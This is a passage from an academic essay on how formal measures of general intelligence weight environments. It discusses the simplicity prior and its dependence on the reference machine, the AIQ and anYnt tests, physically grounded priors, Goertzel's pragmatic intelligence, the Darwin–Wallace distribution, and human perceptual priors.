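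Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, defend weighting by program length more directly. Under the uniform weights of the No Free Lunch theorems, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They think this is a good reason to reject uniform weights. Nearly all problems under those weights have no pattern, and they find such problems no more interesting than predicting coin flips. They argue that a bias toward short programs favors structured problems without favoring any one kind of structure.

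They also prove that this bias lets some learners do better than others. Suppose a function labels every string of n bits 0 or 1, and a learner sees all but k of the labels. If all functions have equal weight, every learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average. If weights depend on program length, the function that labels everything 1 keeps at least some fixed weight as n grows, because its program stays short. Programs for other functions that fit the seen labels must specify the exceptions, and in the proof the weights of these functions shrink toward zero as n grows. A learner that has seen only 1s therefore does better than chance on average by predicting more 1s. In all other cases it can match a coin flip, since either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Its expected error is below one half, but possibly only slightly, and Lattimore and Hutter themselves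 call the result "extremely weak". Almost any unequal weights would also let some learners do better than others, so the result isn't specific to the simplicity prior.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science finds simplicity and complexity side by side, as when particles make up galaxies and people make up nations. They grant that learning theory gives practical reasons to use simple models, but these reasons don't depend on the truth being simple. They also ask why anyone should settle on one hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

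That last complaint doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter, who keep every hypothesis and only weight them differently. Kolmogorov complexity also isn't vague once someone has fixed the reference machine. The objection about foundations is stronger, because a precise definition of simplicity doesn't show that simple environments are common, which is partly an empirical matter. And if two people disagree about what is simple, each may be able to find a reference machine under which they are right.

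### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Program length depends on the machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let U and V be two universal computers, meaning that each can run any program for the other if it first gets an interpreter. Let q be the interpreter that lets V run U's programs. If p is the shortest program for x on U, then q followed by p produces x on V, so

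K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(q).

The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities of x differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. This constant is the same for every x.

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by combining all programs that fit the data so far, with more weight on shorter ones. If some program generates the sequence, the number of prediction errors is at most a multiple of that program's length. An awkward reference machine adds a fixed number of errors, so the choice of machine hardly matters over a million predictions.

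In a measure of intelligence, the constant does not become negligible. It appears in an exponent, so a difference of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by as much as 2^c. Most of the total weight also falls on environments with very short programs, where a few bits are a large part of the length. Suppose that on U a sequence task takes 10 bits and a navigation task takes 15, so the sequence task has 32 times the weight. V has built-in instructions for moving objects, and on it the sequence task takes 14 bits and the navigation task takes 6. Neither length changes by more than 9 bits, but the navigation task now has 256 times the weight of the sequence task. A shift like this can easily reverse the ranking of two agents.

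### Machines made to order

Hibbard showed that for any computable environment μ and any small positive number ε, there is a reference machine on which every agent's total score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's value in μ alone.

To prove this, take an ordinary reference machine U₀ and a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε. Then build a new machine with these rules:

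- The program "1" generates μ.
- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, runs forever and produces nothing.
- A program of n + 1 zeros followed by p does whatever p does on U₀.

The new machine is still universal, since it can run any of U₀'s programs after n + 1 zeros. The shortest program for μ is now one bit long, so μ gets a weight of 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is n + 1 bits longer than before. The old weights added up to at most 1, so the weights of the other environments now add up to at most 2^(−(n+1)), which is less than ε. Since no value exceeds 1, these environments add less than ε to the score, and μ adds V/2.

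If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, the factor of one half disappears and the total score is almost exactly the agent's value in μ. The change to the machine is also tiny. For an ε of 0.001, n = 10 is enough, so the old programs get only 11 bits longer. If μ is chess against some fixed opponent, Deep Blue earns nearly the highest possible score, far above the simple learner that was supposed to beat it. Lattimore and Hutter's claim that the bias toward short programs favors no kind of structure therefore holds only if something restricts the choice of machine.

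AIXI is also vulnerable to the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied what happens when AIXI and the measure use different ones. They call a prior universal if it gives every computable environment some positive weight, which is a weak requirement.

One of their constructions brings No Free Lunch back inside the simplicity prior. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps. On the new machine, every program begins with m extra bits. Wherever an extra bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions at that step before passing them to the environment. Each environment that rewards "left" at a given step then has an equally weighted twin that rewards "right", and what the agent does makes no difference to its expected reward. All agents tie, as they do in Hibbard's equal-score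 result, although the weights still come from program length. (The construction counts every program that generates an environment, not just the shortest.)

Another construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing. For a chosen policy, let ν be an environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture. While AIXI follows the policy, ν and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so experience can't lower its belief in ν. If it deviates, it can expect a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

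Three results about intelligence scores follow:

- For any version of the measure, there is an AIXI, built with a different universal prior, whose score is as close as one likes to the lowest possible.
- For any AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores at most ε while other agents score at least 1 − ε. The prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward.
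- For any computable way of behaving, there is a version of the measure on which it comes within ε of the top score. On one version, doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that scores on the measure are subjective. This is a concession, since Hutter helped invent both AIXI and the measure.

If we dropped the weights and called one agent better than another only when it did at least as well in every environment, no agent would ever rank above another. Dominitz and Manski's decision theory begins with this rule, eliminating options that some other option beats or matches in every possible state of the world. Leike and Hutter prove that the rule eliminates no policy when the environments include all computable ones. For any policy, and any rival that does better somewhere, there is an environment that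 gives the policy full reward from the moment the two first act differently and gives the rival none.

### The search for a natural machine

These machines are contrived, and a defender of the simplicity prior can reply that one should use a natural machine. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without relying on taste.

The most ambitious attempt to identify natural universal machines is Markus Müller's, from 2010, which Leike and Hutter call "remarkable but unsuccessful". Müller considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which is higher when the interpreter is shorter. These probabilities define a random walk from machine to machine. The machines visited most in the long run could reasonably be called natural if the walk settled into stable proportions, but it has no such stationary distribution.

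A more modest idea is to limit the size of the interpreters. One could accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. This would exclude machines that encode a complicated environment as a one-bit program, because the interpreter for such a machine has to contain the environment. Leike and Hutter object that the rule only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of standard machine.

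The limit would also have to be very tight. By their estimates, a dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, or 10 bits for an ε of 0.001. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the standard machine needs an interpreter that encodes the favored policy, ε and the standard machine itself, which doesn't take many bits for a policy like doing nothing. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary programming languages might well allow a machine that favors inaction.

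Other researchers choose machines for their resemblance to the world. Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting lower and upper limits on program length so that no single short program dominates. He favors numerical operations because short programs that use them tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, as the physical world often does. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. They say that, at the extreme, the measure would become a simulated version of reality in which each challenge was as probable as in the real world. These proposals are sensible but give up the original ambition, because the more of the world one builds into the machine, the less program length contributes to the weights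 and the closer they come to a physical prior.

### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness also built a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), to find out how much the choice of machine matters when the agents are realistic and the machine wasn't designed to skew the results.

Legg and Veness use a reference machine that runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. They generate programs at random, symbol by symbol, until an end marker comes up. Shorter programs turn up more often, so this sampling gives them more weight without anyone having to compute K. Each program is an environment that, on every turn, receives the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments can involve chance. They discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 computing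 steps in one turn, but about 90% stay within that limit. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is flipped, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of exactly zero.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order they expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, came first. It learned slowly, so it ranked lower in shorter episodes, but the order of the other agents stayed the same. The ranking also stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape (2, 5, 10 or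 20) and the order in which programs output observations and rewards.

This is decent evidence that an unrigged machine can give sensible results, but it is limited, as Legg and Veness acknowledge. BF was the only machine they tried, and the variations were small. All the agents were general learning algorithms, and several were refinements of one another, so many reasonable sets of weights would probably have ranked them in the same order. Comparing agents with very different strengths, such as a person and a program, is harder.

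### Humans against Q-learning

The anYnt project made that comparison. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes a test meant for people, animals and machines. The test takes its theory from Kolmogorov complexity.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several changes to Legg and Hutter's scheme. They argue that sampling environments by program length produces the same trivial ones again and again, since one with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time. Many environments also reveal nothing about an agent's intelligence, such as those that always give the same reward. Environments in their anYnt project must therefore respond to what the agent does, and must give a random agent an average score of zero.

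Each environment is a set of cells joined by arrows, and each action moves the agent along an arrow. Two objects called Good and Evil move through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, so an agent does well by working out where Good is going. The test has seven environments with three to nine cells each. It allows 20 steps in the smallest and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 across all seven. A person needs about 20 minutes to complete it.

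The designers avoided a two-dimensional grid because it would favor humans and other animals that have an inborn sense of direction and distance. Chollet took the opposite approach in ARC, building every puzzle on a grid so that human test-takers can use what they know about space.

People and a Q-learning program then played in the same environments. The results "did not show the expected difference in intelligence", and according to Legg and Veness, the humans did no better than the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest several reasons. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to store nearly everything about them in its table, and they contained no noise and no other agents that reacted to the player. Each exercise was also independent of the rest, so people couldn't carry over what they had learned. Legg and Veness add that randomly connected cells suit algorithms better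 than people.

Even if all of this is true, the test may not have failed. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues already believe that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and from this they infer that the test doesn't yet put different kinds of individuals on the right scale. In 2007, however, Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. Unless we correct a universal test until humans come out on top, which would mean using human judgment to set the weights, we have to accept that an algorithm as simple as Q-learning may be as intelligent as a person, at least over 350 steps.

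### Weighting by the complexity of solutions

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the project's leaders, favors using program length differently, so that a task's weight depends on how complex its solution is.

The complexity of an environment can be very different from the complexity of its solution. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but the shortest program for an agent that succeeds in it is almost empty. They still weight by the complexity of the environment, because Occam's razor applies to models of the world and not to ways of getting rewards. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues see a practical problem with this weighting. An environment with a short program is always easy, but one with a long program may be hard or easy, since an agent may never encounter the complicated parts. Most of the weight in Legg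 and Hutter's measure therefore falls on easy tasks. An agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above would score very well, but it isn't obvious that it is smarter than one that does fairly well at every level.

Hernández-Orallo had already used the alternative in the C-test, which he developed in the late 1990s with Neus Minaya-Collado. People taking the test continue series of letters by finding the pattern behind each one. The complexity of a pattern is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the program's running time. This quantity is known as Levin's Kt, and a computer can calculate it. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between one sequence running backward and another running forward in steps of two, so the next letter is g. The designers kept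 only series with no rival explanation of similar complexity, which reduces but does not eliminate the influence of the reference machine. People's results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

For interactive tasks, the corresponding definition of difficulty is the complexity of the simplest policy that performs acceptably. A tester can then choose how much weight to give each level of difficulty and concentrate on levels where agents perform differently. The intricate environment that always gives a reward falls in the lowest level, because even the simplest policy succeeds in it.

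This seems to me a better design for a test, but it still requires arbitrary choices. Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance and how to divide the weight between levels. Infinitely many environments can share the same simplest solution, so the tasks within a level need weights as well. The length of a policy, like the length of an environment's program, depends on the reference machine.

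### Simplicity from an observer's point of view

Ebtekar and colleagues approach the choice of machine differently. They accept that simplicity in the abstract can mean anything, because for any set of weights someone can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever has the most weight. They propose instead to measure how accessible something is to a particular observer, given all the information the observer already has, which they call a vantage point.

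The text of *Hamlet*, for example, takes many bits to write out in full. It takes fewer for someone with a compression program, and someone with internet access can fetch it with a one-line command. Someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". In the formal version, a universal computer U can look things up in a store of data q, such as a snapshot of the internet. M^q is Solomonoff induction on this computer. It predicts with all possible programs and gives more weight to those that are short for someone who has q.

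Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor on any data x. Let p be the rival's code and μ_p its predictions. L stands for a predictor's loss, the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the data, so lower is better. Then

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant.

MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which having p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. A rival can beat M^q only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the observer lacks. If its code contains 40 such bits, it can lead by at most 40 bits plus the constant, which depends only on U. A second theorem shows that no short procedure working from q, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to produce a rival with much of this information. For example, a predictor with next year's sports results written into it would easily beat M^q at predicting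 them, but nobody can write that predictor today.

This is a better defense of the simplicity prior than Occam's razor, and it largely avoids Dominitz and Manski's objection. Ebtekar and colleagues guarantee that no predictor the observer could realistically have built would have done much better than M^q. They don't assume that the world is simple, and they admit that M^q may predict badly.

The drawback is that the prior now depends on the observer. Ebtekar and colleagues show that any finite store of data can be built into the machine, so Solomonoff induction from a vantage point is ordinary Solomonoff induction on another machine. Choosing a vantage point therefore amounts to choosing a reference machine. The advantage is that what the observer knows and can look up now determines the choice, so it isn't a matter of taste.

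This may be enough for a predictor, but not for a measure of intelligence. The theorem covers prediction, where the next observation arrives whatever the predictor guessed, and no similar bound holds for an agent's score. An agent that never opens a door doesn't find out what is behind it, so a dogmatic prior can ruin AIXI's rewards even while its predictions about the path it follows remain good.

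A measure also needs a single vantage point for all the agents it compares, because otherwise their scores aren't on one scale. If that vantage point is the testers', the weights reflect what humans know, including what evolution has encoded in their genes, and the simplicity prior becomes relative to the human species. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a common starting point, a minimal machine U that everyone could agree on and that is easy to build from the laws of physics. That would make the prior less dependent on any one observer, but the choice of machine would then depend on physics.

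## Weighting environments by the structure of the physical world

If the choice of reference machine has to depend on physics, we might as well use a physical prior and take the weights from physics directly. Nobody can list all the environments in the physical world and count how often each occurs, so in practice we have to describe what they have in common and give more weight to environments with those features.

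### What physical environments have in common

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick describe several such features, although their aim was to explain neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical parameters. A grayscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible versions. Writing down an arbitrary rule that gave each version a probability of showing a cat would take that many numbers. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters do such tasks quite well. Lin and colleagues think this is because the photographs come from physical processes, whose probabilities tend to follow simple formulas.

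They work with the Hamiltonian, which in physics gives the energy of each state of a system. They define it as minus the logarithm of the state's probability, so likely states have low energy. Four features keep the formulas short:

- Low polynomial order: Hamiltonians in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4, so no term multiplies more than four variables together. One reason is that the sum of many small random influences tends to follow a bell curve, and a bell curve has a quadratic Hamiltonian.
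- Locality: things directly affect only what is right next to them, so most of the possible terms are zero.
- Symmetry: the same rules often hold after a shift or a rotation, so many of the remaining terms share a coefficient.
- Hierarchical generation: complicated things arise through a series of simpler steps. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of the early universe's density fluctuations. These in turn determine the pattern of radiation that still reaches us, of which the Planck satellite recorded about a trillion measurements. Each step takes only a modest number of parameters to specify.

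A small example shows how much locality and symmetry restrict the possible rules. Ten lamps stand in a ring, each on or off, and a fixed rule uses their current on-off pattern to determine the pattern a second later. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and each can be followed by any of the 1,024, so there are 1,024^1,024 possible rules, a number with 3,083 digits.

- With locality, a lamp's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Three lamps have eight possible patterns, and a rule for one lamp says "on" or "off" for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules per lamp. For the whole ring there are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.
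- With symmetry as well, every lamp follows the same rule, which leaves 256.

If all 1,024^1,024 rules have equal weight, an agent that sees what follows one arrangement learns nothing about what follows another, as in the No Free Lunch theorems. If only the 256 rules are possible, one observation can be enough to identify the rule. Suppose that, going around the ring, four lamps are off, one is on, one is off and four are on. This arrangement contains all eight patterns of three neighbors, so an agent that sees what follows it can predict every later arrangement.

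Lin and colleagues give a similar count for n successive air pressures at a microphone. A quadratic Hamiltonian for them has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 501,501 for 1,000 readings. If only neighboring readings interact, 2n = 2,000 remain, and if the same rule holds at all times, 3 remain. (The last two counts leave out linear terms, which vanish if we measure each pressure as a difference from the average.)

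Roberts (2021) argues in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that a theory of particles would have about 2^N interaction strengths if every group among N parts of a system could interact in its own way. Measuring them would take nearly every experiment one could perform, so the theory would have nothing left to predict. Limiting interactions to k parts at a time reduces the number to about N^k, and allowing only neighbors to interact reduces it to a multiple of N. If the strengths are also the same everywhere, the number no longer grows with the system. For example, once physicists have measured the electric charge, they can predict the result of more or less any experiment with light and matter.

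Roberts connects this simplicity to the observers, who are themselves small, local parts of the universe, so the experiments they can perform and understand involve local correlations. An experiment that compared a large share of all the particles in a vast region would look like noise to them. His most speculative suggestion is that such observers could not exist without laws of this kind. If he is right, any other species would find the same sort of laws as we do, which is what a universe-relative prior needs. But the simplicity then depends on which experiments an observer can do as well as on the world.

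These features are a reason to give little weight to most of the 1,024^1,024 rules, but they don't determine how to divide the weight among the remaining 256, one of which switches every lamp off permanently. To divide it, we would need to know how often each kind of environment occurs, and that depends on what we count.

### What the laws of physics leave open

According to *Universal Intelligence*, a definition of intelligence should not be limited to particular senses, environments or goals. The laws of physics are the same for every species, but they don't determine any of these.

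Nearly all of the universe by volume is near-empty space, where an agent has nothing to act on, so weighting environments by volume would give almost all agents nearly the same score. Weighting by mass would favor stars and hot gas, and weighting by the number of living things would favor places where bacteria live. The laws of physics don't determine which weighting to use, because they are the same everywhere and so don't favor one place over another. Counting only places where an agent can survive would make the weighting depend on the agent's body. A person would die almost at once on Venus, where a suitably built probe can work for an hour or two.

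The same place also contains different environments at different scales, as a pond does for a heron and a bacterium. Lin and colleagues note that the Hamiltonian's higher-order terms tend to become negligible when we observe only large-scale variables, so even its degree depends on scale. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, attribute the success of neural networks at recognizing images to structure at an intermediate scale. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and correlations among groups of pixels help tell a cat from a dog. They compare this to materials science, which often explains a material's behavior by structures much larger than atoms but much smaller than the sample. A prior that included only the laws for particles would give no special weight to the scale at which cats and dogs differ.

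Sensors matter because they can hide a simple law. Suppose each arrangement of the lamps has been randomly assigned its own number from 1 to 1,024, and the agent sees only that number. The lamps still follow a local, symmetric rule, but the agent can infer little about what follows number 18 from what follows number 17. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that if we discard some of a simple system's variables, or observe only arbitrary functions of them, the real data we get are usually "a mess".

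Roberts's account offers a partial answer. A theory with few interactions is simple only when we write it in terms of certain variables. We could therefore test agents with sensors that respond to these variables, as eyes and microphones roughly do. This excludes the random code, but it leaves open which of sight, hearing and smell to give the agents, and how sharp each sense should be.

We also have to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that earlier formal work treats the two as separate, with the agent's computation outside the environment. In the physical world, an agent is made of the same matter as everything around it. Whether we count its eyes, hands or notebook as part of the agent can affect its score, just as the rules about memory affect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

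The largest gap is that the laws of physics don't determine an agent's goals. They describe how a stone falls, but not whether an agent should catch it, dodge it or time its fall. Giving all goals equal weight doesn't help much. Suppose every goal has an equally weighted opposite that gives a reward of 1 − r wherever the first gives r, and agents learn their score only at the end. Then all agents average 0.5, much as in Hibbard's equal-score result. To avoid this tie, a test's designers have to tell agents their goal, give them rewards they can learn from along the way, or favor some goals over others.

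Survival has some appeal as a goal because agents that don't survive drop out of the world without anyone having to score them. But survival depends on much more than intelligence. Many species outnumber humans by several orders of magnitude, although their individual members adapt poorly to new situations.

### Environments that compute with numbers

In a revised version of his finite model, Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. The language has a fixed amount of memory and no recursion, so every environment has finitely many states. Programs can also use true random numbers. Actions, observations and rewards are numerical.

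Numbers let an agent learn from situations that are similar but not identical, because two numbers can be close, whereas two symbols from an unstructured set are only the same or different. Suppose an agent sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a short program computes the reward for setting x as 1 − |x − 0.6|. The agent gets 0.6 for trying 0.2 and 0.8 for trying 0.4, which suggests that a higher setting might earn more. If the program instead looked up an unrelated reward for each setting, the agent couldn't use these two results to predict a third.

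This model captures one regularity of the physical world, that small changes often have small effects. It has no built-in locality, symmetry or hierarchy. In a program with 50 variables, any variable can directly affect any other, and each can follow its own rule. Environments with something like space or solid objects would appear only when a program happened to produce them.

Each program determines what the agent observes and what earns rewards, so the sensors and goals don't come from any particular species. They don't come from physics either, and a typical goal might be to keep some arbitrary combination of variables high. Human judgment enters through the programming language, which determines which programs are short. Hibbard defends numerical operations partly on the grounds that the best human efforts to predict the world use them. He admits that our definition of intelligence ultimately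 depends on "the intuition we develop from using our minds in the physical world", so his prior reflects physics as humans understand it.

### Explicit weights for environments and goals

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, separates the choice of goals from the choice of environments. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, introduces a measure called pragmatic general intelligence. He designed it for humans and practical AI systems, which are fairly general but also specialized for certain environments and goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula as

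Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(μ, g, T, π),

where the sum runs over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T.

- ν(μ) is the weight on the environment.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight on the goal in that environment. Finding water might get a large weight in a desert and almost none in a lake.
- τ(g, μ, T) is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. It would rule out judging a search for water after one step.
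- V(μ, g, T, π) is the total reward agent π can expect for pursuing the goal over the interval.

These agents receive the goal as an input, whereas those in Legg and Hutter's scheme have to discover it from rewards.

A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides achievement by the resources the agent uses. An agent that achieves 0.8 with four units of resources scores 0.2, while one that achieves 0.6 with two units scores 0.3 and ranks higher. We can measure energy, time and memory physically, but Goertzel combines them into a single number, so someone has to decide how much memory to count as equal to one second.

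He also defines the breadth of an agent's intelligence to distinguish general from narrow AI. Breadth is the entropy of the agent's efficiency across combinations of environment, goal and interval, weighted by ν and γ, so it is high when success is spread over many combinations. An agent can therefore count as broad under one set of weights and narrow under another.

The formula works with any weights. If ν puts all its weight on kitchens and γ puts all its weight on cooking, the formula measures skill at cooking. If ν follows program length, ν comes close to the simplicity prior. The formula's advantage is that two testers who rank agents differently can find out whether they disagree about environments or goals. Goertzel also describes a way to estimate the measure by observing a real system in its real environment. If the weights come from such observations too, a dolphin and a person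 are each scored against their own way of life, so their scores aren't on a common scale.

### What agents can easily tell each other

Goertzel had already proposed a source of weights in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009). His embodied communication prior measures simplicity by how easily agents with bodies can communicate something within their community, rather than by program length. Tying a knot, for instance, takes many words to describe but only a moment to show someone who has hands and can watch. Goertzel presents the idea as a way to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism".

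This proposal fills more of the gaps than the others. Agents that live together share a place. They can point only at things they can sense, at a scale where their bodies work. Some goals are also much easier to explain than others.

But the weights now depend on the community. An animal that communicates by electric signals in muddy water can't point at a distant tree, and one without hands can't demonstrate a knot. Goertzel's definition doesn't specify humans, but he applies it to them. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe link the prior to the evolution of human intelligence, which they think arose largely from people's need to deal with each other in shared surroundings. They say that any program that handles memories of events, facts, skills and sensations "in a roughly humanlike way" counts as simple under the prior. In *Maximal Algorithmic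 Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference*, Goertzel (2020) describes it as the prior relative to which "human-like agents" try to be intelligent. *General Intelligence in the Everyday Human World*, a book chapter by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), also discusses the human body.

One could apply the embodied communication prior to every possible community and average the results, but then the communities would need weights. Goertzel and Monroe recognize a version of this problem when they say that such a measure always depends on who defines complexity. They add that the definition matters at the medium scale where real intelligence operates, even if it doesn't matter in the limit. The embodied communication prior is best understood as a method for constructing a prior for a given species, including humans. It could show what the human prior has in common with those of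 other social animals, which would be useful even though each prior would still be relative to a species.

### Environments shaped by selection

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues also think that a realistic measure must include other agents. The simplicity prior covers some programs that generate worlds with life, and even intelligent life, but on many reference machines these worlds have almost no weight. Adding three-dimensional space and simple physics wouldn't guarantee other agents either, since Mars has both but no known agents. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social problems. A test without other agents would therefore leave out much of what distinguishes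 human intelligence.

They don't want to copy human surroundings by hand, because the result would be anthropomorphic and useless for measuring intelligence far beyond ours. They propose to let selection fill environments with agents. They call the result the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the two naturalists who discovered natural selection, and construct it as follows:

1. Give all agents the same finite sets of actions and observations, and rewards between −1 and 1. In effect, they all have the same body.
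2. Draw an environment μ with room for m agents, using the weights 2^(−K(μ)). It must treat all agents alike, so that swapping two of them makes no difference.
3. Draw m agents independently, again with more weight on shorter programs.
4. Let the agents act. After each step, take each agent's average reward so far, R, and remove the agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are constants. Replace every agent removed.
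5. After each step, also replace the environment with probability c, keeping the agents. This favors agents that can adapt over those that suit only one environment.
6. After i steps, let q(π) be the probability of finding agent π in a given position. The Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree i gives an environment with agents π₁ to π_m the weight 2^(−K(μ)) · q(π₁) · … · q(π_m).

For example, let δ be 0.5 and ε be 0.01. At each step, an agent with an average reward of 1 has a 1% chance of removal, one with an average of 0 has a 26% chance, and one with an average of −1 has a 51% chance. If these averages stay constant, the chance of surviving ten steps is about 90% for the first agent, about 5% for the second, and less than 0.1% for the third.

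How much selection accomplishes depends on where the replacements in step 4 come from. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow two options, one of which is to draw them from the original weights, as in step 3. How common an agent is in the long run then depends on its original weight times its average lifetime. With the constants above, average lifetimes range from about 2 steps to 100, so selection can favor one agent over another by a factor of at most 51. A program six bits shorter than another has 64 times its original weight, which is more than selection can offset. Sophisticated agents with long programs would therefore remain about as rare as before.

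The other option is to draw replacements from the current probabilities q. Successful agents then multiply, and their advantage grows with every step. Only this version seems likely to produce the sophisticated agents that the distribution is meant to provide, unless ε is so small that the best agents hardly ever die.

The paper that introduced the distribution acknowledges that it can't be computed, because it relies on the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of both environments and agents. It would remain intractable even with computable substitutes for K. The paper also acknowledges that the distribution has infinitely many versions, because someone has to choose m, i, c, the removal rule and the reference machines. Higher values of m and i make the measure more social, but the construction doesn't determine how social it should be.

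The distribution avoids tying the measure to one species, because it contains no human bodies, language or surroundings and accepts any kind of agent. But it does this by leaving out most of physics. All agents have identical bodies by design, programs of no particular physical kind determine the rewards, and the weights treat agents and environments as independent, which its creators acknowledge is untrue in nature. The Mars example can also be used against the distribution, because if environments count by how often they occur in the universe, lifeless places like Mars should get far more weight than places like Earth. A measure of intelligence may reasonably favor environments that contain other agents, but physical frequency doesn't support that preference.

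As a practical substitute, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest building tests in stages. Testers put a first generation of agents into shared environments, tend to keep those that score highest, and add new agents for the next stage. The agents they keep become part of the next test, so the difficulty can rise beyond the human level. But if the first generation consists of programs that people happen to have written, later agents' scores will depend partly on how well they handle the way those programs behave.

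## How well human assumptions match the physical world

If the assumptions people are born with accurately reflected the physical world, the human prior and the physical prior would give environments similar weights, and it would matter less which one a test used. Since nobody can directly compare the weights on whole environments, researchers compare one quantity at a time, such as the angle of an edge or the length of a life. They also study people's mistakes, because people's judgments reveal more about their assumptions when they have less evidence.

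### Edges in photographs

The most careful comparison concerns the angles of edges. Vision scientists often describe seeing as Bayesian inference, in which the brain combines a noisy measurement m of an angle θ with a prior:

p(θ | m) ∝ p(m | θ) · p(θ).

The noisier the measurement, the more the prior p(θ) influences what a person sees.

Researchers at New York University used this to infer the priors of five observers. On each trial, an observer looked at two arrays of small striped patches and judged whether the right array's average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise from the left's. In a clear array all the patches had the same tilt, while in a noisy one the tilts varied with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. When observers compared a noisy array with a clear one, the noisy array looked closer to horizontal or vertical than it was, and this bias was up to 12 degrees larger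 than for the clear array.

In the Bayesian model, the size of this pull is roughly the variability of the measurement times the slope of the logarithm of the prior. A prior with peaks at horizontal and vertical has zero slope at the peaks and at 45 degrees, where it is lowest. The pull should therefore vanish at these angles and be largest between them, and it did. People judge angles least precisely at 45 degrees, yet the pull vanished there, so imprecision alone can't explain the pull.

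The researchers then measured the angles of edges in a large collection of photographs of natural scenes. The distribution peaked at horizontal and vertical, and its peaks and troughs were about as high as those of the observers' priors. They also used this distribution as the prior in their model, without adjusting it to fit anyone's judgments. For the pooled data, it predicted the judgments better than the six-parameter prior they had inferred from those same judgments. A uniform prior didn't predict the pull at all.

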